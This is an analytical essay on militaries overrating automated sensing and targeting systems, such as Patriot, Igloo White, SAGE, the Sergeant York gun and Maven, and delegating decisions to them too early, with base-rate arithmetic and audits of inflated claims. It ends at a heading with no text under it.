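# Overrated military sensing and analysis systems and the decisions handed to them too early

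## What it means to overrate a system and delegate to it too early

Armed forces have used automated systems to find, identify and track targets since the 1960s, and their leaders have repeatedly given these systems work they could not do reliably. On 22 March 2003, two days into the US-led invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado, as Kelsey Atherton recounts in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

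Two separate mistakes can lead to deaths like these. People may hold a false capability belief, a wrong idea of what a system can do, in which conditions and how reliably. They may also delegate too much to it. To delegate is to leave a judgement or an action to the system, and delegation is premature when nobody yet has evidence that the system can do that task in those conditions. Lee and See draw a similar distinction in *Trust in automation* between trust, an attitude that rests on beliefs, and reliance, a behaviour. Workload, shortage of time and an operator's self-confidence also affect reliance, so a person may trust a system and never switch it on, or rely on one they doubt because they are too busy to do the task themselves.

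Overrating a system can be harmless if nobody acts on the false belief. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program worked well in perfect conditions, but after a small change to them it was right only about 25% of the time, while its own estimate of its success rate was about 90%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report in the trade publication Defense One. Anyone who accepted that estimate would have badly overrated the program, but it was still an experiment and had no authority to make decisions.

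An institution can also delegate to a system too early without holding a false belief about it, as the Patriot record shows. Friendly aircraft identify themselves to air defences by answering a coded radio query, which the military calls "identification friend or foe". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that this equipment performed very poorly in Iraq. It added that this should have surprised nobody, because many training exercises had exposed the same fault. The Army nevertheless sent its Patriot batteries to war set up to operate largely automatically. Someone in the institution therefore knew about the fault, though the crews may not have.

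Handing a task to a machine can also be the right decision. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because the flight computer sets the angle of climb better than they can. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue against a rule that a person must always have direct control.

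### Leaders and operators

A leader who has seen test results and briefings buys the system, decides how many people will work with it and writes the rules for its use. An operator at the screen sees a stream of alarms instead, and has perhaps a few seconds to assess them.

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) say that operators "misuse" automation when they rely on it too much and "disuse" it when they neglect it. Designers and managers "abuse" it when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may stem from a design or management decision made years earlier.

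The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's ship-borne Aegis system have very similar automatic functions, including launching a missile without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how differently the two services ran them. The Army preferred the automatic mode and trained crews with drills that critics called rote. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each radar track, and its training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. Neither policy reliably prevented disaster. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that their system had correctly identified as civilian.

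### Four routes to delegation

The most visible way to delegate a decision is through a formal rule, such as those in the F/A-18 flight manual and the Army's later air-defence manual. The Army manual restricts Patriot crews to manual mode against aircraft but describes automatic engagement as typical against ballistic missiles. Outsiders can compare a written rule with the evidence. The United States also has a published standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. According to the Department of Defense's 2023 summary, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and the weapon must have shown adequate performance "under realistic conditions". This is a fair standard for judging whether delegation is premature, though an update of the directive is pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous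 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

Militaries can also delegate decisions through their choice of operating mode. A Patriot crew may identify each radar track themselves or let the computer do it. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer ranks the threats and a person fires. In automatic engagement, the computer fires unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, citing how little time a crew has to decide about a ballistic missile. The two modes can differ less in practice than on paper. In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. A researcher quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

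A military can delegate decisions to a system without a formal order if the people who used to do the checking are gone. The Maven Smart System is the US military's data-fusion and targeting software, built by Palantir. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a cell of twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This may be purely a gain in efficiency, or it may also leave too few people who know enough to doubt a proposed target. We can't tell which from the headcount alone.

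A fast tempo has the same effect even when no staff are cut. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, they used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one target every 86 seconds. Twenty people working round the clock could spend less than half an hour of one person's time on each of 1,000 targets. The rate alone does not prove that anyone skipped a check, because the real staff was presumably larger and planners can do their target vetting (checking that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current) before a war starts. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington that September. Steven Feldstein, a former US official,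 described a further overestimate to O'Connor, saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". On that view, the software may disappoint its buyers even if it works as intended.

### Calibration, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability in the conditions of use. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They say trust has poor "resolution" if it hardly changes when a system becomes much worse, and lacks "functional specificity" if a person trusts or distrusts the whole system without distinguishing between its functions.

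A belief about what a system can do is too vague to test unless it names the task and the conditions. A Patriot crew in 2003 had good reason to trust their battery against ballistic missiles, because the Defense Science Board judged eight of nine such engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But that record was no reason to trust the battery to tell a jet from an anti-radiation missile. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the whole debate on military AI for lacking this specificity, since the limits of one type of system often do not apply to another.

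Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In another fatal Patriot shootdown of 2003, a battery classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the operator approved the recommendation to fire without examining the other information he had. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground before the crew intervened. Both errors can occur with a decision-support system, software that analyses data and suggests options, even though a person can reject its suggestions.

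Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that is correct, or more reliable than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the Vincennes crew's rejection of correct data as the military example. They also point out that aversion is not simply the reverse of automation bias. Strong automation bias rules out aversion, but a well-calibrated person shows neither.

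Soldiers may be averse to AI as well as too trusting of it. A study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) ran experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found aversion, where many had feared automation bias. Among people in general, the preference depends on the task. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment.

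### How a good test score can support a false belief

Calibration is hard even for a careful leader with honest test data, and the reason is arithmetic. Take a system that detects 95% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. What the operator needs to know is something else: when an alarm sounds, how likely is it to be right? That depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the system examines. If the system detects a fraction *d* of hostile objects, flags a fraction *f* of harmless ones, and the base rate is *p*, then

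share of alarms that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that half of the objects in the test are hostile, and that in the field only one in a hundred is.

| Per 1,000 objects | Test | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects | 500 | 10 |
| Correct alarms (95% of hostile) | 475 | 9.5 |
| False alarms (5% of harmless) | 25 | 49.5 |
| All alarms | 500 | 59 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | about 16% |

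Both columns describe the same system. The test report's "95% of alarms correct" is accurate for the test, but a leader who read it and expected the same accuracy in war would be wrong.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) gives US defence programme managers a similar example, an imaginary cargo scanner that catches 90 of 100 threats but also flags 500 of 10,000 harmless items. Only 15% of its alarms are right. Developers judge the scanner good by its detection and false-alarm rates, but operators judge it bad because most of its alarms are false, and they may start ignoring them. In 1987, someone on an American warship off Bahrain had turned off an audible radar alarm because the beeps bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when a visual warning flashed for an incoming Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

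Real base rates can be far lower than one in a hundred. During 30 days in Iraq, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. For even half its alarms to be right, a detector that caught 95% of those missiles could wrongly flag at most about one flight in 4,800. According to the Defense Science Board's public account, the batteries engaged the nine missiles and fired on two friendly aircraft. Two of the eleven targets were therefore friendly, even though the batteries wrongly engaged only about one flight in 20,000.

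Such a system can still be useful. In the field column above, it raises no alarm for 941 objects, and about 940.5 of them are harmless, so it would be reasonable to let it clear objects but not to let it fire on the ones it flags. Cazares recommends sending flagged items to a second, better scanner, which in her example raises the share of correct alarms from 15% to 81%. In a targeting cell, the second check is often a person with time to look, and a smaller staff or a faster tempo removes that check. The arithmetic also favors the system by assuming that the 95% and 5% rates from testing hold in the field. In the Air Force's test, accuracy collapsed after a small change in conditions.

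### The kinds of evidence

Audits of claimed results compare what a unit said it destroyed with photographs, wreckage or other independent records. They can measure an overestimate, but they seldom show who believed the claim or what that person decided because of it. In tests and exercises the right answer is known, which is rare in combat, but the organisers choose the conditions and the base rate. False-alarm records show how often false alarms occur in real use, though a missed threat may not be logged.

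Accident investigators can use witnesses and recordings to follow one chain of events closely. Even so, the Defense Science Board conceded that data on the friendly-fire incidents were often insufficient to establish exact causes, and the Pentagon released only a summary of the board's report. Official inquiries can examine what leaders knew and ordered, though a government usually sets their terms. Both kinds of investigation take place because something went wrong, so they don't show how often similar systems work well.

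An experiment can isolate a cause because researchers can give similar people different advice and compare what they do, but its conditions are far from those of combat. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed 236 West Point cadets, who spent a median of 12 minutes on a hypothetical identification task. The researchers say they cannot prove that training explains the cadets' better-calibrated trust.

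Studies of current operations cover the newest systems but have the least access to records. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Project Maven, the programme that grew into the Maven Smart System, had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a serious problem for anyone who claims it did. The finding does not establish that the software caused the rise in civilian deaths, because a campaign's intensity, targets and rules of engagement can all change in the same months.

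## Claimed results checked against other sources: trucks in Laos and Scud missiles in 1991

Igloo White was a network of sensors that the United States dropped along the Ho Chi Minh Trail from late 1967 so that its aircraft could find and bomb North Vietnamese trucks. North Vietnam supplied its forces in South Vietnam along the trail, a web of jungle roads and paths through Laos. Each year the US Air Force reported how many trucks it had hit there, and outsiders could compare that figure with other evidence.

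### How McNamara came to order a barrier

The United States began bombing North Vietnam in early 1965, in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, and within about a year Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had lost faith in it. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon part-time, suggested building a 160-mile line of mines, barbed wire and strongpoints across Vietnam and Laos instead. McNamara asked the military for its opinion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that the line would need six or seven Army divisions and take up to four years to complete. All the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed it too.

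McNamara then turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the government on defence. Their study, which began on 13 June 1966 with ten days of Pentagon briefings, was not an entirely independent test of the idea. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, reports that McNamara had specifically asked the scientists to evaluate a barrier. He had already given the Army money to start developing one, and he decided to test the concept before reading their conclusions.

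On 30 August the Jasons told him that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's operations in the South. They recommended a barrier of sensors and small mines, with aircraft to attack whatever the sensors detected, and thought it could be in place about a year after approval. They also warned that the North Vietnamese could trick the sensors, sweep the mines, bring in anti-aircraft guns and find routes outside the sensors' coverage, all of which they later did.

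McNamara sent the study to the Joint Chiefs but did not wait for their reply. On 15 September he put an Army general, Alfred Starbird, in charge of the project and gave him a year to get it working. Nalty reports that the Chiefs then endorsed the project, provided that it took no money from other military projects. Admiral Grant Sharp, the Pacific commander, remained opposed. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, called the plan "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical".

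McNamara had good reason to want an alternative to Rolling Thunder, but the failure of the bombing was not evidence that sensors would succeed. His deadline forced the Air Force to finish testing the equipment in combat. In *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*, a secret Air Force report later declassified, Gatlin (1968) complained that people expected too much of the system before anyone had time to find out what it could do. By the end of March 1968, four months after operations began, no type of sensor had met its specification.

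### From sensor to strike

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of about half a dozen beside a road. Acoustic sensors floated down on parachutes, caught in the trees and picked up engine noise and voices. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the soil like darts, with only a weed-shaped antenna showing, and picked up vibrations. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* reports that aircraft dropped over 20,000 sensors in Laos and that 80% worked after the drop. Their batteries soon ran down, however. Of the 886 sensors that crews had dropped in the main truck area by 23 March 1968, Gatlin counted 177 still active.

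The sensors' radio signals were too weak to reach a ground station, so a converted airliner circled overhead and relayed them to Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. Two IBM computers there collated the signals. Every five minutes they produced a new printout for each of four target assessment officers, most of whom were lieutenants.

The officers looked for sensors that activated in order along a string. If two sensors stood 500 metres apart and the second activated 106 seconds after the first, something had passed them at about 17 km/h, a plausible speed for a truck on a jungle road. How long each sensor stayed active gave a rough idea of the number of trucks. When an officer was satisfied that he had found a convoy, he radioed its position, speed and direction to an airborne command post. The command post could then send a forward air controller, a pilot who locates targets for other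 aircraft, to look for the trucks and call for a strike if he saw them.

The centre, run by a unit called Task Force Alpha, impressed its many visitors. Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon research official who toured it in May 1968, described the flow of data as "virtually fully automated" and admitted that it was hard to resist "the beauty and majesty of the Task Force Alpha temple". He still doubted whether the campaign was slowing the flow of supplies. Data collection was automatic, but the result depended on a lieutenant's reading of a page of numbers.

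In these early months a pilot normally had to see the trucks before anyone bombed them, so the Air Force relied on the system to search for trucks but not to decide whether to strike. That visual check later weakened. From the dry season of 1968–69, aircraft over some parts of the trail took their orders from Task Force Alpha. In 1971 Brigadier General William Evans told reporters that the sensors could not locate each truck precisely, so aircraft covered the whole zone with wide-area weapons. A crew could now bomb a stretch of jungle using only sensor data.

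### False alarms and countermeasures

Wind, rain, thunder, gunfire and animals could set off a sensor, and frogs were a particular nuisance. The officers at Nakhon Phanom had to tell convoys from these false alarms. They seldom learned whether they had been right, so they had no way to judge how much to trust the sensors. Gatlin found that the lack of feedback made them less willing to report targets and less confident about the ones they did report.

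Between December 1967 and March 1968, according to Nalty, the centre reported 4,665 possible targets and aircrews confirmed 547, or 12%. The other 88% should not be counted as false alarms. Of the 1,114 reports that Gatlin lists as unconfirmed in January 1968, 374 were cases in which the pilot saw nothing. The other 740 were apparently not properly checked, because the weather was bad, no suitable aircraft was free, or strikes and other operations were already under way nearby. Pilots confirmed 79 reports that month, so they found trucks in about 17% of the cases in which somebody seems to have looked. Even that figure may be too low, since a convoy could disappear under the trees before a pilot arrived.

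The search for soldiers on foot went worse. It depended on "gravel", aspirin-sized mines that were supposed to pop underfoot loudly enough for the acoustic sensors to detect. Rain and humidity quickly ruined the explosive. Colonel Roland McCoskrie, who commanded an air wing at Nakhon Phanom, drove a staff car over some weathered gravel without setting off any mines.

*Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) recounts how North Vietnamese soldiers shot sensors out of the trees, removed their batteries and played recordings of truck noise to them. Nalty reports that Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, head of North Vietnam's logistics department, said his men believed they could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run by the aircraft's gentler dive and the slower fall of whatever it released. New roads were an even greater problem for the Americans, whose planners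 could place sensors only along known roads. The North Vietnamese built a mile or two of new road a day, often under the jungle canopy.

### Counting the trucks

Traffic on the trail was heaviest in the dry season, from November to May. The Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war over southern Laos, reported destroying or damaging 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. For 1970–71, Nalty gives the original figure as 20,926 and says that the Air Force later removed about 1,500 trucks under stricter criteria, while Rosenau cites an Air Force claim of 25,000 trucks destroyed and many more damaged.

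The AC-130 gunship, a cargo aircraft fitted with guns and night-vision sensors, accounted for 12,741 of the 20,926 trucks claimed. AC-130 crews tried to videotape their attacks, but photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the hits the crews reported. Fires and explosions tended to blind the cameras, so some of the unverified hits were probably real, but a hit did not always destroy the truck. Air Force officers disagreed about the totals. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews claimed a truck only if it blew up or burned. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who had served in an air control centre during the campaign, called the numbers "impossible to prove".

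In April 1971 the staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee wrote that the Air Force's claimed total for the last year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. They added that most US officials took about 30% off the Air Force's numbers. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) used a formula that took off 75%. A claim of 20,000 trucks would fall to 14,000 with the first discount and to 5,000 with the second.

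The Senate comparison weakens the Air Force's claims but does not disprove them, because it compares a whole season's losses with the stock of trucks at one moment. A country that keeps importing trucks can lose more in a year than it owns on any one day. Crews could also damage the same truck twice if North Vietnamese mechanics repaired it in between. The historian Eduard Mark, whose analysis Air & Space Forces Magazine cites, found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. Mark argued that the claims were not far enough off for historians to dismiss them at once, but he did not think the correspondence proved them.

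The import figures in Nalty's history give this defence limited support. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in all. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 36,000 in the three dry seasons up to spring 1971. North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971, but Nalty thinks it was probably preparing for its 1972 offensive, not replacing trucks it had lost.

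The claims are even harder to reconcile with the Air Force's own estimate of traffic. In spring 1971, analysts at Task Force Alpha thought that about 3,375 trucks were working the trail at any given time. If crews really hit 20,926 trucks that season, they hit about six times that number. The analysts may have underestimated the fleet, since they relied partly on sensors that did not cover every road, but they would have had to miss a great many trucks to account for the difference.

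Estimates of how much cargo got through differ just as widely. The Seventh Air Force first reported that only about 12% of the cargo that entered Laos in the 1970–71 dry season had not been destroyed or used along the way. General William Momyer, one of its former commanders, later estimated that about a quarter of the cargo reached the troops in South Vietnam. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, estimated that more than two-thirds of what North Vietnam sent down the trail reached the battlefield.

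None of these figures measures Igloo White on its own, because the published totals do not separate trucks that crews found through the sensors from trucks they found by other means. The AC-130s located most of their targets themselves, and Gatlin notes that in the early months a pilot often spotted a convoy at the same time as the sensors detected it. The Air Force did run night strikes that relied on sensor data and radio navigation, but Major General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's operations chief, doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" with them. An inflated truck count is therefore evidence that the Air Force overrated its bombing campaign. The evidence that it overrated the sensors came mainly from elsewhere, in 1972.

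### Where the sensors worked, and how the programme ended

The Seventh Air Force was more cautious about the sensors than McNamara was. Its 1967 plan described them as an addition to existing ways of finding trucks, not a substitute, and warned against treating them as "a panacea".

The sensors proved most useful in a battle they were not designed for. In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded the US Marine base at Khe Sanh, near the Laotian border, and commanders diverted sensors to defend it. The Marines used the sensor data to aim artillery and stopped a night attack on one of their hilltop outposts. Part of the attacking force apparently turned aside across ground without sensors and stormed another position, which the Marines held only after savage fighting. Colonel David Lownds, the base commander, said the sensors saved lives by doing the work of manned outposts.

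The sensors had a much easier task at Khe Sanh than in Laos. Large enemy units were closing in on one small place along a few routes, so the base rate was high, and people detected moving near the base were probably enemy soldiers. Brigadier General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief, worried that success there would make people overrate the sensors' ability to find troops elsewhere.

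When North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery in March 1972, the sensor system had been operating for more than four years, yet it had missed much of the build-up. The Air Force's Pacific commander asked why, and the analyst C. V. Sturdevant blamed the Air Force's assumption that the sensors covered the road network, not the sensors themselves. They covered only the roads the Air Force had found, and analysts had read a lack of signals as a lack of traffic.

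By then the ground barrier had long been abandoned. North Vietnamese artillery had disrupted construction south of the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams, and work had stopped in early 1968. McNamara left office at the end of that February. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, by then Secretary of Defense, announced the barrier's cancellation, saying it "did not work out as expected."

Igloo White lasted until the 1972 invasion drew American aircraft away from the trail to the battlefields and to North Vietnam's ports and railways. The Air Force shut down the computer at Nakhon Phanom that December, 20 months after the Senate staff challenged the truck count. The United States had spent $1.68 billion on surveillance equipment and about $200 million a year on operations. Nalty, writing for the Air Force, concluded that its airmen had spent almost five years trying "to do the impossible".

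### Patriot and the Scuds

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. Rosenau concludes that coalition aircraft and special forces failed to find and destroy the launchers, although the effort helped persuade Israel to stay out of the war. Once Iraq had launched a Scud, the defence depended on Patriot, the system later involved in the 2003 shootdowns. Its designers had built it mainly to shoot down aircraft, and the Army had since upgraded it to engage short-range ballistic missiles.

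On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, which made Patriot, that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The Army later put its success rate at over 80% in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel. In April 1992, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject, the Army lowered these figures to over 70% and over 40%.

Some of the difference came from the word "intercepted". Brigadier General Robert Drolet told the House hearing that Bush's use of the word meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. On that definition, Patriot could have had an intercept rate of 98% without stopping a single warhead. A Patriot missile of that time exploded near its target and threw out metal fragments, which would destroy or disable the warhead in only some engagements. The missile might explode too far away to do any harm. The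 fragments might hit the Scud's body and leave the warhead to fall and explode, or they might push the warhead off course, which helps if it lands in the desert but not if it lands in another suburb.

Iraq's modifications to its Scuds made a hit less likely to destroy the warhead. Iraq had lengthened the missiles to increase their range, and many broke up as they fell back through the atmosphere. A Patriot could then explode beside a piece of the fuselage while the warhead continued towards the ground. A crew or a television audience could mistake this for a success.

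The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Army's evidence in *Operation Desert Storm: Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed* (1992). The Army was highly confident that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in about 25% of engagements. The GAO found the strongest evidence, such as radar data showing Scud debris just after a Patriot exploded or a recovered Scud containing Patriot fragments, for only about 9%.

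There is strong proof of success for 9% of Patriot's engagements. Critics have often quoted this figure as Patriot's success rate, but the true rate could be higher. The Army was partly to blame for the poor data. Commanders in Saudi Arabia had not used portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought Patriot had almost completely failed. He first pointed to Israel, where the number of damaged apartments had gone up after the Patriots arrived. Robert Stein of Raytheon disputed both his data and the comparison. The comparison is weak because Iraq fired only a few dozen missiles at Israel, so a single hit on a crowded street could change the total.

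Postol's next argument was stronger. He and his colleague George Lewis collected television footage of the engagements and examined it frame by frame. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), they reported no clear case in which a Patriot destroyed a warhead, and many in which the Patriot missed or the warhead exploded on the ground. They concluded that the success rate was very low and possibly zero.

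The Army and the physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that news cameras could not measure such fast events. At 30 frames a second, a Patriot and a Scud flying towards each other could close by about 100 metres between frames, so an apparent miss might have been a near miss or a hit. Lewis and Postol replied that many of the misses were far larger than this error. Jeremiah Sullivan and colleagues later reviewed the argument in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999) and found no valid technical objection that overturned the video analysis.

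The explosions on the ground are Lewis and Postol's best evidence because they do not depend on the cameras' frame rate. But the footage covers only some of the engagements, filmed from wherever the television crews happened to be. It is enough to rule out a warhead destruction rate anywhere near 98%. The true rate was probably low, but nobody has the data to calculate it. All these rates also exclude the Scuds that Patriot never engaged, including the one that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran after a software failure.

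### Why operators and auditors disagree

In both disputes, many cases had no clear evidence either way, and the two sides judged them differently. In Laos, a gunship crew that saw a flash under the trees might report a destroyed truck, while a photo interpreter who found no wreck the next day might reject the claim. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, operations staff claimed too much and intelligence staff confirmed too little. The discount that the CIA and DIA applied to the claims also lacked clear evidence, because it was an arbitrary percentage rather than a count of trucks.

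Both sides also had interests to protect. The Air Force treated destroyed trucks as a main measure of its campaign, and one special operations commander complained that forward air controllers were "telling commanders what they want to hear". Raytheon sold missiles, and the Army had a programme to defend. Among the critics, the Senate staff wrote during a bitter political conflict over the war, and Postol was already a well-known sceptic of missile defence. The magazine that partly defends the truck count belongs to an association that supports the Air Force.

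These motives are reason enough to check a number, but not to reject it. An audit is most persuasive when the claim conflicts with the claimant's own records, as the truck count does with Task Force Alpha's estimate of the fleet. That conflict makes it very unlikely that the Air Force hit 20,926 trucks, though nobody knows how many it did hit. The Patriot reviews do not settle what Bush believed. Drolet explained the word "intercepted" 14 months after the speech, and the explanation leaves open whether Bush knew in February 1991 that an intercepted Scud could still explode.

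## What tests and exercises showed, and what was done with the results

Because of McNamara's deadline for Igloo White, the Air Force finished testing its sensors in combat. An operational test, in which a system's ordinary users try it in conditions meant to resemble combat, can reveal the same faults without a war. But the organisation that runs the test often also owns the system, and can decide who sees the result and whether to change anything.

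### SAGE and the Sky Shield exercises

In the late 1950s the US Air Force began using computers to track aircraft over North America. Until then, controllers had used slide rules and marked flight paths in grease pencil on Plexiglas. In the new Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, radars sent data to 250-ton IBM computers in reinforced bunkers. A controller pointed a light gun at a blip on his screen to mark it as pending, and the mark changed once the blip's track matched a flight plan. If an aircraft strayed from its plan and did not answer the radio, a fighter took off to look at it. If bombers attacked, the defenders would send fighters first, then fire Bomarc and Nike missiles at any bombers that got past them.

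NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, expected its northern radars to detect up to 95% of the aircraft that flew straight at them, and counted on 12 to 20 minutes' warning of a bomber attack, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*. The two governments reportedly told the public that the defences were 99% effective, though nobody had yet tested the whole system against a large force of bombers.

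On three days between 1960 and 1962, the United States and Canada grounded their civil aircraft and tested their air defenses against a simulated Soviet attack in the Sky Shield exercises. In the first exercise, in September 1960, about 360 fighters took off 1,129 times to meet 310 bombers. The second, in October 1961, lasted 12 hours and included eight British Vulcan bombers. The third was mostly a rehearsal for clearing civil aircraft from the sky.

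Nearly half of the low-flying bombers escaped detection. Of the aircraft detected, 40% later evaded the tracking radars by changing their height or formation. If that rate holds for the low-flying bombers, the defenders kept track of only about three in ten of them. SAGE tracked less than a third of the total distance flown within radar coverage. NORAD had prepared for advanced electronic jamming, but the bombers also dropped chaff, metal-coated filaments that fill a radar screen with false echoes. The operators had to go back to tracking by hand, which left the bombers hidden until they were well within range of their targets.

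The defenders in the Sky Shield exercises would have intercepted at most a quarter of the bombers, according to Smithsonian magazine. *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, a page from the Air National Guard's 142nd Wing, gives the same figure for the second exercise.

General Laurence Kuter, NORAD's commander, objected to any scoring. He said that the purpose was to train people to use the system, and that safety restrictions and the absence of simulated nuclear explosions had distorted many of the results. He was right about the distortion, and safety rules probably held the fighters back. But other conditions made the defense look better than it would have been in war. NORAD counted anything below 5,000 feet as low and admitted that a real enemy would fly lower still, where radar coverage was weakest. A real attack would also have destroyed some of the equipment.

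The Royal Air Force's eight Vulcans took part in the exercises only in 1961. Smithsonian magazine reports that one of them was the defenders' first "kill" of the day, and that the rest of its group got through and landed in Newfoundland. The popular story in British accounts is that all eight reached their targets without loss, and some versions say the Royal Air Force did this in both 1960 and 1961.

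NORAD gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff a full report but otherwise kept it secret. The Department of Defense would not even acknowledge that it had measured the results in detail, and most of them stayed secret until 1997, 36 years after the second exercise. There was a good reason for this, since the Soviet Union could have used the report to learn how to get through the defenses. But the secrecy also prevented anyone outside the system from checking the official assurances against the evidence.

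The bomber force made more visible use of the exercises than the defenders did. Johnson (2025) argues in *Operation Sky Shield* that Strategic Air Command learned from them how vulnerable its high-altitude formations were and switched to single bombers flying low. The command then objected to a fourth Sky Shield, saying that smaller regional exercises gave better and cheaper training, and NORAD gave up the continental test. SAGE stayed in service into the 1980s. Keeping it was not necessarily a mistake, because plotting by hand was unlikely to have caught more bombers, and long-range missiles soon made the bomber a smaller part of the threat.

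### The Sergeant York gun

In the 1970s the US Army worried about Soviet helicopters that could rise from behind trees, fire at a tank and drop out of sight before a gunner could aim. It wanted an armoured vehicle whose radar and computer would find aircraft, rank them by threat and point the guns, so that the crew only had to fire. To save time, the Army asked for proven parts. Ford Aerospace won the competition in 1981 with a design that put two 40 mm guns and a radar derived from the F-16 fighter's on an old tank chassis. The Army named it the Sergeant York and planned to buy more than 600.

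Using proven parts did not guarantee that the whole system would work. A fighter's radar looks for aircraft in the air, but this one had to pick out a hovering helicopter among trees and hills. The Army still ordered production in 1982, before running a full operational test.

Congress had meanwhile grown tired of letting the services evaluate their own weapons, and in 1983 it created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Pentagon. Further production of the Sergeant York came to depend on new trials in 1985. Crews fought mock battles in California and then fired live ammunition at drones in New Mexico. John Krings, the first director, reported that the gun was better than the Army's existing one but did not adequately protect friendly forces in simulated combat and was out of order too often.

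Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it. A working radar might not have saved it, because newer Soviet helicopters carried missiles that outranged it.

Almost every account of the Sergeant York includes two stories. In one, the turret swung round at a 1982 demonstration and aimed at a stand full of visiting officers. In the other, the radar locked on to a latrine exhaust fan. Both stories come from journalists, not from a published test report, and the case against the gun does not depend on them.

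The correction came about three years after the production order, before any crew had to rely on the gun in war. Krings did not answer to the Army, and Weinberger could withhold money. If NORAD had any internal critics, they had neither that independence nor the power to withhold funding.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

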